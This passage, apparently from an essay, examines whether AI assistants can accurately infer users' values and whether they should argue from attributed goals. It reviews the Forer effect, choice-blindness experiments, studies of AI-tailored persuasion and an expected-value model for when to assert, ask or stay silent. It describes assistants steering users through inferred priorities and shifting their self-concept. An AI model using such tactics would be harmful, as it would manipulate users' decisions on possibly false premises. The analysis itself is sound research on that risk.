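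A random sample would fix this problem, but participants' agreement would still be the only test of whether a claim was true. People may agree with a claim because it would fit almost anyone, or they may go along with one that is false.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes the classic demonstration of the first problem, a classroom experiment with 39 psychology students. The students took a test covering their hobbies, reading, job duties, and secret hopes and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. The sketches were all identical, and Forer had taken most of their 13 statements from a news-stand astrology book.

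The students rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.3. The average in replications from the 1970s and 1980s was 4.2, according to teaching slides from the University of Western Ontario.

Forer's students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13, or 78%, almost exactly the share that Monteiro and colleagues' participants accepted. The match is a coincidence, and many of the tool's inferences were much more specific than Forer's statements. But Forer's result shows that people can accept this much of a description that contains no information about them as individuals.

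| Forer's statement, in short | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You sometimes doubt whether you made the right decision | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You like some variety and dislike restrictions | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Security is one of your major goals in life | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Your sexual adjustment has caused you problems | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations are rather unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

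Two of these statements concern values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Of the 39 students, 37 accepted the one about variety and 28 accepted the one about security, so at least 26 accepted both. They weren't necessarily wrong, because most people want some of each. But their agreement doesn't show which value they would put first, which an assistant needs to know when the two conflict. If an assistant told Ruth that she values both her family and her independence, she would probably agree, but the assistant would learn almost nothing about which job she should take.

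Forer concluded that asking people about a whole description is more misleading than asking about single statements. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and still rated the test 4 out of 5. Monteiro and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about inferences one at a time.

### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

Forer's statements were true of most people, but in experiments on *choice blindness*, people accept claims about themselves that contradict what they said minutes earlier.

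Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse people's answers to a survey about moral issues. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news. The experimenter then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reworded versions that made two of the three answers mean the opposite. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

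Participants corrected the reversal, or said afterwards that something had felt wrong, in only 47% of cases. Of the 160 people, 69% missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original answers judged the recorded explanations and all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

People noticed reversals more often when they had answered strongly, but they still missed 31% of them when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else. Politically active people were better at noticing reversals on current issues than on general principles, which suggests that having already thought about the particular question helps.

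Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) found an even lower detection rate in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. During a Swedish election campaign, they altered people's answers to a political survey so that the answers placed them in the opposing camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

Whether such tricks have lasting effects is less clear. In Sweden, people's voting intentions shifted after the experiment. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Participants there were also less confident about the reversed answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so the reversed answers may have felt slightly wrong to them. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about people's own survey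 answers made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. The paper notes that this feedback was flattering, and that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy" instead of open-minded.

A recent version of the experiment used chatbot answers, so it tested people's opinions about text rather than about themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. But nine people who hadn't reported any swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so people can have doubts and say nothing. A user's silence after an assistant makes a claim about her is therefore very weak evidence that she agrees.

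People have good reason to trust a form they filled in themselves, and less reason to trust an assistant's opinion of them. Users should therefore be more sceptical of a model's false inferences than Hall and colleagues' participants were of their reversed survey answers. But those participants had just given a definite answer that they could have remembered, while a user who has never ranked family against career has no earlier answer to compare with the assistant's claim.

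### What 77% agreement could mean

If users accept some false inferences, the share they accept can be very different from the share that is true. Let *t* be the share of inferences that are true and *f* the share of false ones that people accept, and suppose that people accept 95% of the true ones. For 77.2% of all inferences to win agreement,

0.95*t* + *f*(1 − *t*) = 0.772, so *t* = (0.772 − *f*) / (0.95 − *f*)

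| Share of false inferences that people accept | Share of inferences that are true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 29% |

Hall and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the reversed answers. If people accepted false inferences as often, 77% agreement would mean that only 60% of the inferences were true. Monteiro and colleagues planted no false inferences, so their study can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth. The share of people who accept a false claim probably also depends on the type of claim. It must be close to zero for a wrong name and is probably higher for wrong claims about goals and values.

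### False feedback from an AI

No published experiment appears to have tested both whether people accept an AI's false claims about their values and whether those claims change how they describe themselves. Several experiments have tested parts of this.

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people filled in sham astrology and personality assessments and played an investment game. They then read invented predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half received only positive predictions and half only negative ones. Positive predictions from the AI scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity in the researchers' baseline group. Those from astrology scored 0.7 points lower, and those from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's.

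People rated negative predictions 1.2 points less valid than positive ones, which puts the AI's negative predictions at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. People who were more interested in investing found the predictions more convincing, while those who did better on tests of analytical thinking were not significantly more sceptical. The study included no genuine predictions, so it can't show whether people would have found those more convincing than the invented ones.

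Presenting a claim as personal may also make it more believable. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that in earlier research, people often rated the same description more favourably when they thought it was written for them. An assistant that remembers past conversations can present any claim as personal.

People also respond emotionally to random feedback about themselves. In *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people random feedback on adjectives that might describe them. The participants believed it came from another person, ChatGPT or a more advanced AI. They rated positive feedback as more pleasant than negative, and this difference did not depend significantly on the supposed sender. The researchers measured feelings and brain activity but not whether people believed the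 feedback.

An AI may influence how people describe themselves even without making claims about them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 people rate themselves on 20 traits before and after chatting with GPT-4o for an average of about nine minutes. GPT-4o rated itself on the same traits. Among people who talked about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, self-ratings moved closer to GPT-4o's. Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts.

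People's self-ratings may also have moved closer to GPT-4o's because a pleasant conversation made them feel better about themselves. All participants talked to a chatbot with the same personality, and 12 of the 20 traits were positive. If GPT-4o rated itself highly on those, anything that improved participants' view of themselves would have moved them closer to it. Giving different participants chatbots with different personalities would help test this explanation. The study also measured self-ratings only once after the chat, so it doesn't show how long the shift lasts.

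False feedback can become partly true. In *The Influence of Trait and State Creative Self-Efficacy on Creative Behavior*, people who received false praise from a supposed expert became more confident in their creativity and then produced more original work. An assistant that wrongly tells someone they value independence might likewise lead them to act more independently, which would seem to confirm the claim.

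### Telling insight from suggestion

People don't believe everything they hear about themselves. Most of Forer's students rejected or doubted the statement that their aspirations were unrealistic, and most participants in Yun and colleagues' blind comparison preferred their questionnaire's chart to the AI's. Experiments in *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* suggest that people take in feedback selectively, which keeps their self-view stable and positive. This selectivity should protect them more against false criticism than against false praise, but it may also lead them to dismiss true criticism.

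An inference can also show people something true that they had overlooked. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants compared the tool to a journal and said it brought up things "that maybe I wouldn't have been aware of". Suppose Ruth had asked an assistant nine times in six months how to turn down weekend work. She might never have noticed the pattern, and an assistant that pointed it out would tell her something useful about her priorities.

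Observers can't always tell whether a user has learned something about their own values or has been swayed by the model's suggestion. This was the case when one of Yun and colleagues' participants began to doubt his own answer about national security.

One way to test whether users agree with a model's inferences because they fit them specifically is to mix in inferences the model made about other people, without saying which are which. If a user accepts 77% of the inferences about her and 70% of those about strangers, most of her agreement doesn't depend on whom the inferences were about. Forer noted that trained clinicians had done fairly well on similar matching tests, while people who claimed to read character from handwriting had not.

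Researchers could also reverse an inference at random, so that half of the users read that they put security above independence and the other half read the opposite. If 60% of each group agreed, at least 20% of people would probably have agreed with whichever version they saw. This would directly estimate how suggestible people are about claims that rank one value above another, which are the claims that matter most to an assistant.

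The most informative test would compare inferences with later choices. A model would infer the priorities of every user, but the researchers would show the inferences to only half of them, chosen at random. Months later, they would check how many people in each half had made a choice that fitted the inference. In this invented example, half of all users would make such a choice anyway:

| | Users who never saw the inference | Users who saw it |
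|---|---|---|
| The model had found something true | 70% | 70% |
| The model had only suggested something | 50% | 70% |

An inference that predicts the choices of people who never saw it reflects something true about them, while one that predicts only the choices of people who saw it has influenced them. If it predicted 60% of choices among people who never saw it and 70% among those who did, it would have done some of both.

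Until researchers run such tests, showing users the evidence is a partial safeguard. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study used links from inferences to source messages to find where a mistake came from. The same links would let Ruth judge the evidence for "puts family first" as well as the conclusion.

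## What do these error rates mean for an assistant that argues from a user's goals?

Suppose the assistant had answered Ruth's request for a resignation letter with "Your family comes first for you, and a start-up will take up your evenings, so think again before you resign." This reply appeals to a reason Ruth supposedly already accepts, so it is harder for her to dismiss than the assistant's own opinion of start-ups. A mistake would also do more harm, because a wrong guess about her priorities could lose her the job, while a wrong guess about her taste in letters would only mean a second draft.

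The general form of the argument is "you care most about X, this plan harms X, so reconsider". In Ruth's case, it needs three premises:

| Premise | What would support it | What Ruth's conversation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth values her family | Almost any sign of care | She wants to see her daughter's play |
| She ranks family above what the new job offers | An occasion when she gave up one for the other | Nothing |
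| The new job would harm her family life | Facts about the start-up's hours and travel | Nothing |

Even if all three premises are true, Ruth may be right to resign. People who put family first still accept a small loss of family time for a large gain at work. A much better salary might be worth one late evening a month, especially if it pays the mortgage. The argument therefore also depends on how much harm the job would do and how much Ruth would accept.

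### Combining uncertain premises

When users rated inferences about themselves, they accepted about 77%. That figure probably overstates accuracy, but suppose a model is right 77% of the time about whether a user values something, and equally often about whether that value comes first. If the two inferences are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.77 × 0.77, or about 59%. Adding a third independent premise at 77% lowers the chance to 46%, so the argument would more likely than not contain a mistake.

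Attributions about the same person are rarely independent. If two attributions each have a 77% chance of being right, the chance that both are right could be anywhere from 54%, if the model never gets both wrong, to 77%, if it always gets both right or both wrong. Errors tend to coincide when they have a common source, such as a pasted letter that the model misattributed to Ruth. One attribution can also imply another. Ruth can't put her family first without valuing it, so if there is a 77% chance that she puts it first, there is also a 77% chance that both attributions are right.

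The user's plan creates another kind of dependence, and it weakens the argument considerably. People who put family first tend to turn down jobs that would harm their families. Suppose 1,000 parents receive offers from start-ups, 700 of them put family first, and half of the jobs would seriously cut into family life. Family-first parents accept 20% of the harmful jobs and 80% of the others, while career-first parents accept 80% of both. (These numbers are invented.)

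| | Accept a job that would harm family life | Accept a job that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Family first | 70 of 350 | 280 of 350 |
| Career first | 120 of 150 | 120 of 150 |

Among all the parents with offers, 35% put family first and have an offer that would harm their family life. Among the 590 who accept, only 70 (12%) are in that position. Someone who asks for a resignation letter has probably already accepted, which suggests either that the job suits her family or that family doesn't come first. An assistant that ignores this would make its argument mostly to people the argument doesn't fit.

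Ruth's acceptance is much weaker evidence if she has missed a fact, such as a clause in the contract about working at weekends. The assistant would then help her most by pointing out the clause, which it can do without inferring what she cares about.

### Why a ranking is harder to infer than a value

A single remark can reveal that someone holds a value. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion and wants the reunion to strengthen family bonds. The paper's method would record "family bonds" as one of the user's values. But the remark doesn't reveal how much the user would pay for stronger bonds, or whether a cousin's tight budget matters more to them than a pleasant setting.

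Small errors in estimating two values can reverse their order. Suppose Ruth rates family at 5 and career at 4 on a six-point scale, and a model's estimate of each is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. The model would always come within one point of her answers, whereas Gemini came that close only 63.6% of the time in Yun and colleagues' study. Of the nine equally likely combinations of the two estimates, six put family above career, two give a tie and one puts career above family. Even this unusually accurate model would therefore fail to find the right order a third of the time.

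To claim that Ruth cares *most* about her family, the model must also compare family with everything else she values. Some of those values may be hard to separate. If Ruth wants the new job so she can pay off the mortgage and give her daughter a secure home, her family is a reason to take it as well as a possible reason to refuse.

### How often do assistants argue this way?

No study appears to have counted how often assistants argue against a user's plan by citing a goal they have attributed to the user. The closest evidence is a simulation that counts a much broader kind of statement and an analysis of real conversations with older models.

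The simulation comes from *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). Language models played both user and assistant in conversations of up to ten exchanges, generated in October and November 2026. The assistants ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6-luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Across the 21,840 conversations analysed, a trained classifier classified 74.7% of the assistants' messages as presenting the user as having a mental state, such as a feeling, a wish or a plan.

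That share was 17.2 percentage points higher when the simulated user wanted personal guidance than in ordinary use. It also rose by 11.1 points when the assistant was instructed to put the user's comfort first and go along with whatever the user said. Most of this second increase came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose share rose by 29.7 points, while the other three models' shares rose by 3.0 to 4.5 points. Instructions to promote the user's independence also raised the share by 6.1 points. Giving the assistant five facts about the user made no significant difference, perhaps because it was also instructed not to infer anything beyond them.

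The 74.7% figure is far higher than the rate of arguing from users' goals would be. The classifier also counts "What do you want to ask me?", because the question treats the user as wanting something, as well as "It sounds like you have a great plan in place" and messages that only repeat a feeling the user has just described. The study still shows that assistants talk about users' mental states very often, especially in conversations where an argument about priorities is likely to come up.

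Huang and colleagues studied real conversations with Claude from one week of February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sampled 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then classified how the assistant had responded to the user's values.

| Response to the user's values | Share of these conversations |
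|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% |

Reframing means acknowledging the user's concerns while directing the user towards another perspective, so this category is closest to "you care about your family, so reconsider". It was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users requested harmful or explicit material, and Claude typically countered the user's values with ethical ones.

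In 15.3% of the reframing cases, Claude expressed a value with the same label as one the user had stated. Reframing cases made up 6.6% of the conversations, so a rough estimate is that Claude appealed to a user's stated value while steering the user elsewhere in about 1% of conversations. The true rate could be higher, because the method would not match "family bonds" with "closeness", or lower, because Claude may have mentioned the value without using it as an argument. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded only values that users had stated. The count therefore omits arguments from values Claude had inferred, which are the arguments most likely to be wrong.

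### Do arguments tailored to a person persuade more?

If arguments from a user's own values were unusually persuasive, wrong attributions would be more dangerous, and companies would have a stronger motive to build assistants that use such arguments. Early results suggested they might be. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the recipient's psychological profile, across studies with 1,788 people in total. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) noted that tailoring political messages to people's demographics had not made the messages more persuasive in their own study, though they expected other methods might work.

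The best-known positive result on tailored persuasion has since weakened. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 had the information, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. But GPT-4 may have won because it argues well, so comparing GPT-4 with and without the information is a fairer test of tailoring. The paper originally reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds of agreement by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the study can't rule out that tailoring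 had no effect.

A much larger study found a very small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. Giving models information about the participant, such as an explanation of the person's initial opinion, made them more persuasive by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. By comparison, a plain instruction to be persuasive achieved 8.34 points, and a prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29.

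Another prompt used moral reframing, presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. Of everything the study tested, this is closest to arguing from what a user cares about, and it was significantly less persuasive than the plain instruction. The models may have misjudged people's values, or people may have disliked the approach. Either way, an assistant that gives Ruth facts about the job probably loses little persuasive power by leaving out claims about her priorities. It still has to get the facts right, because the methods that made models more persuasive in this study also made them less accurate.

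Other studies are just as mixed. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that personalised its side of a debate did worse than a fixed written argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a system with information about the listener can always ignore it, so researchers would learn more by asking which kinds of tailoring help than whether tailoring helps at all.

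Models can also change people's minds about decisions in their own lives. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), 106 Americans each described a real decision they were facing, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 then argued against whichever side each person leaned towards. Their views moved towards GPT-5's position significantly more than those of a control group who chatted about something unrelated. GPT-5 would have argued the opposite side if they had leaned the other way, so its success doesn't show that its advice was good for them. The study didn't compare tailored arguments with generic ones.

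People may also give an assistant's arguments too much weight. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendations in an invented scenario. The results suggest that people are more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert, even when the assistant's messages aren't personalised.

### Does false tailoring persuade too?

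Users would have some protection against false claims about them if those claims made an argument less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested something similar in two experiments with a total of 1,300 Americans. Participants read short posts, written by either GPT-4.5 or people, that asked for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiousness, and some were tailored to a reader who differed in these respects. For example, a religious, conservative older man might see a post written for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

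These are the average persuasiveness ratings from the second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| The post was | Written by GPT-4.5 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.94 | 4.40 |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| Tailored to someone else | 4.55 | 4.44 |

On ratings, false tailoring made GPT-4.5's posts significantly less persuasive in both experiments, and correct tailoring made them no more persuasive than generic ones. But in the second experiment, readers donated 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus to each correctly tailored post, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. In the first experiment, correct tailoring did not significantly increase donations.

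Getting the reader completely wrong lowered a post's score by only about 0.4 points, and GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts still scored about as well as anything people wrote. The mismatches were also fairly easy to notice, because people know their own age and religion. A false claim that Ruth puts family first might lower the score less, since people in the choice-blindness experiments defended opinions they had never held. No published study seems to have tested arguments built on false claims about a person's values.

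### Assert, ask or stay silent

An assistant with a guess about a user can argue from it, ask about it or leave it out. The best option depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the argument's premises are true, *b* the benefit of making a sound argument, *c* the harm of making an unsound one, and *k* the cost of a question in time and irritation. Staying silent counts as zero. Assume for now that users always answer correctly, and that an assistant that asks goes on to argue only if the answer is yes. The expected values are then:

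- arguing at once: *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- asking first: *pb* − *k*

Arguing beats silence when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). Asking beats silence when *p* is above *k*/*b*. Asking beats arguing when (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *k*, because asking always subtracts *k* but prevents the harm *c* when the guess is wrong.

Suppose a sound argument has a value of 1, an unsound one has a value of −3, and asking the user a question first subtracts 0.2. If *p* is the probability that the argument is sound, the assistant should stay silent when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and argue without asking when it is higher.

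| Probability that the premises are true | Value of arguing at once | Value of asking first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.60 | −0.10 | Stay silent |
| 30% | −1.80 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 59% | −0.64 | 0.39 | Ask |
| 77% | 0.08 | 0.57 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.75 | Argue |

Arguing from a goal the assistant has attributed to the user is barely better than saying nothing when the attribution has a 77% chance of being right. If the argument depends on two independent attributions, each with that chance, the chance that both are right is only 59%, and making the argument does more harm than good on average. An assistant that checks each attribution separately could therefore approve both and still make an argument it should have left out.

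The values of *b*, *c* and *k* are assumptions, and they vary with the decision. If a wrong argument about leaving a job does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should ask unless it is 99% sure. For small matters, it should hardly ever ask. When *k* is greater than *bc*/(*b* + *c*), asking is never the best option, however sure the assistant is. Suppose a right guess about British or American spelling does 1 unit of good, a wrong one does 1 unit of harm, and interrupting the user does 0.6 units of harm. Then *k* is above *bc*/(*b* + *c*), which is 0.5, so the assistant should use the likelier spelling without asking.

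### When users' answers are unreliable

Users don't always answer correctly, particularly when the question suggests the answer. If an assistant asks Ruth "Your family comes first for you, doesn't it?", she may say yes out of politeness, or because it sounds like what a good mother would say.

Let *s* be the share of true claims that users confirm and *f* the share of false claims they accept. The value of asking becomes *psb* − (1 − *p*)*fc* − *k*, because the assistant now sometimes gets a yes to a false claim and makes a harmful argument anyway. With the same values for *b*, *c* and *k*, the range in which asking is best shrinks as users become easier to lead:

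| How users answer | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 0.20 and 0.93 |
| They confirm 95% of true claims and accept 10% of false ones | 0.40 and 0.91 |
| They confirm 95% of true claims and accept 50% of false ones | 0.69 and 0.84 |

If users accept more than about 68% of false claims, asking is never the best option.

The last row uses roughly the rate at which people missed reversals of their own survey answers, which may be too pessimistic for a conversation with an assistant. If it is right, Ruth's agreement is only weak evidence that the assistant's premises are correct. If the assistant is 59% sure of its premises and Ruth agrees with them, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they are correct to 0.95 × 0.59 divided by (0.95 × 0.59 + 0.50 × 0.41), or 73%. Arguing is worthwhile only above 75%, so the assistant should stay silent even after Ruth agrees.

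The wording of the question can greatly reduce *f*. "How do the hours at the new job compare with what you have now, and does that matter to you?" contains no claim for Ruth to accept. It also gives her a chance to mention that the start-up lets her finish at three, which would settle the matter without any discussion of her values. Open questions take somewhat more effort to answer, but in this example the extra effort would be worth it to move from the last row of the table to the one above.

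### What the laboratories ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that say their models should look beyond the literal request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which is also used to train Claude, says Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and care about their long-term well-being while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. It also says Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally.

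Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 versions), the assistant should likewise address what the user's request implies, without overstepping. The Spec is more explicit about when to ask. When a request is unclear, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the bother of a question, which is the same comparison as (1 − *p*)*c* against *k*. The Spec also forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

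Anthropic's emphasis on long-term well-being gives a model more reason to bring up a deeper goal that the user hasn't mentioned, while OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty gives it a clearer method for deciding whether to ask first. Neither document specifies how confident a model should be before it tells a user what she cares about. A model could follow either one and still tell Ruth "your family comes first" if it was wrongly confident that this was her underlying goal.

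### Making the argument safer

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to quote what the user said. For example, it could tell Ruth, "You mentioned that you want to be free on the evening of the 14th," which is true and which she can check. It couldn't truthfully tell her, "You told me your family comes first," because she never said that. An assistant that looks for a quotation before it argues will catch many attributions that have no basis in the conversation. But it can still infer too much from a genuine quotation, for example by using Ruth's remark about the play to rank her family against her career.

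Marking a guess as a guess helps if the wording reflects how likely it is to be true. "I may be wrong, but it sounds as though time at home matters a lot to you" invites correction in a way a flat statement doesn't. But if the assistant adds "I may be wrong" to everything, users can't tell its weak guesses from its strong ones. A hedge at the start of a long argument is also easy to forget by the end, when the conclusion relies on the guess as if it were settled.

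An assistant can often avoid attributing a goal to the user by making its argument conditional: "If being home in the evenings matters more to you than the work itself, ask about the launch schedule before you resign." This is good advice whatever Ruth values, because she decides whether the condition applies to her. The assistant is responsible only for the claim about the job, which it can check. A conditional can still suggest an idea to someone, and an assistant that mentioned only evenings at home would favour one side. It could balance this by also naming what Ruth might gain from the job.

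Correction matters most when the assistant has a memory. If Ruth replies that her husband looks after their daughter in the evenings, the assistant should drop the argument and delete the stored claim behind it. Otherwise it may raise the same objection when she asks about a promotion next year. Users can only correct mistakes they notice, so correction works better for facts than for values.

### The case against too much caution

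An assistant that checks every guess would be exhausting to use. If each question subtracts 0.2, five questions cancel the benefit of one sound argument, and someone who wanted a short letter may give up before the third question. People also reasonably expect an assistant that has helped them for months to remember what they are working towards. A friend who asked Ruth whether she cared about her daughter would seem obtuse or insulting.

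Silence can also do harm, though the formula above counts it as zero. If Ruth is about to make a mistake by her own standards, an assistant that notices and says nothing lets her down. An assistant that doesn't mention a goal still isn't neutral, because it chooses what to emphasise and leave out, and those choices may fit someone else's priorities better than hers.

These objections are strongest when the user has stated the goal and the conflict is a matter of fact. Ruth said that she can't have a gap between her two salaries. If the dates in her letter would leave her unpaid for three weeks, the assistant should tell her immediately: "You said you can't have a gap between salaries, but these dates leave one from the 13th to the 3rd." It doesn't need to ask first whether she cares about the mortgage, because she stated the goal herself and the dates show the conflict. It also doesn't need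 to work out how she ranks her salary against anything else, because she described the gap as something she couldn't have.
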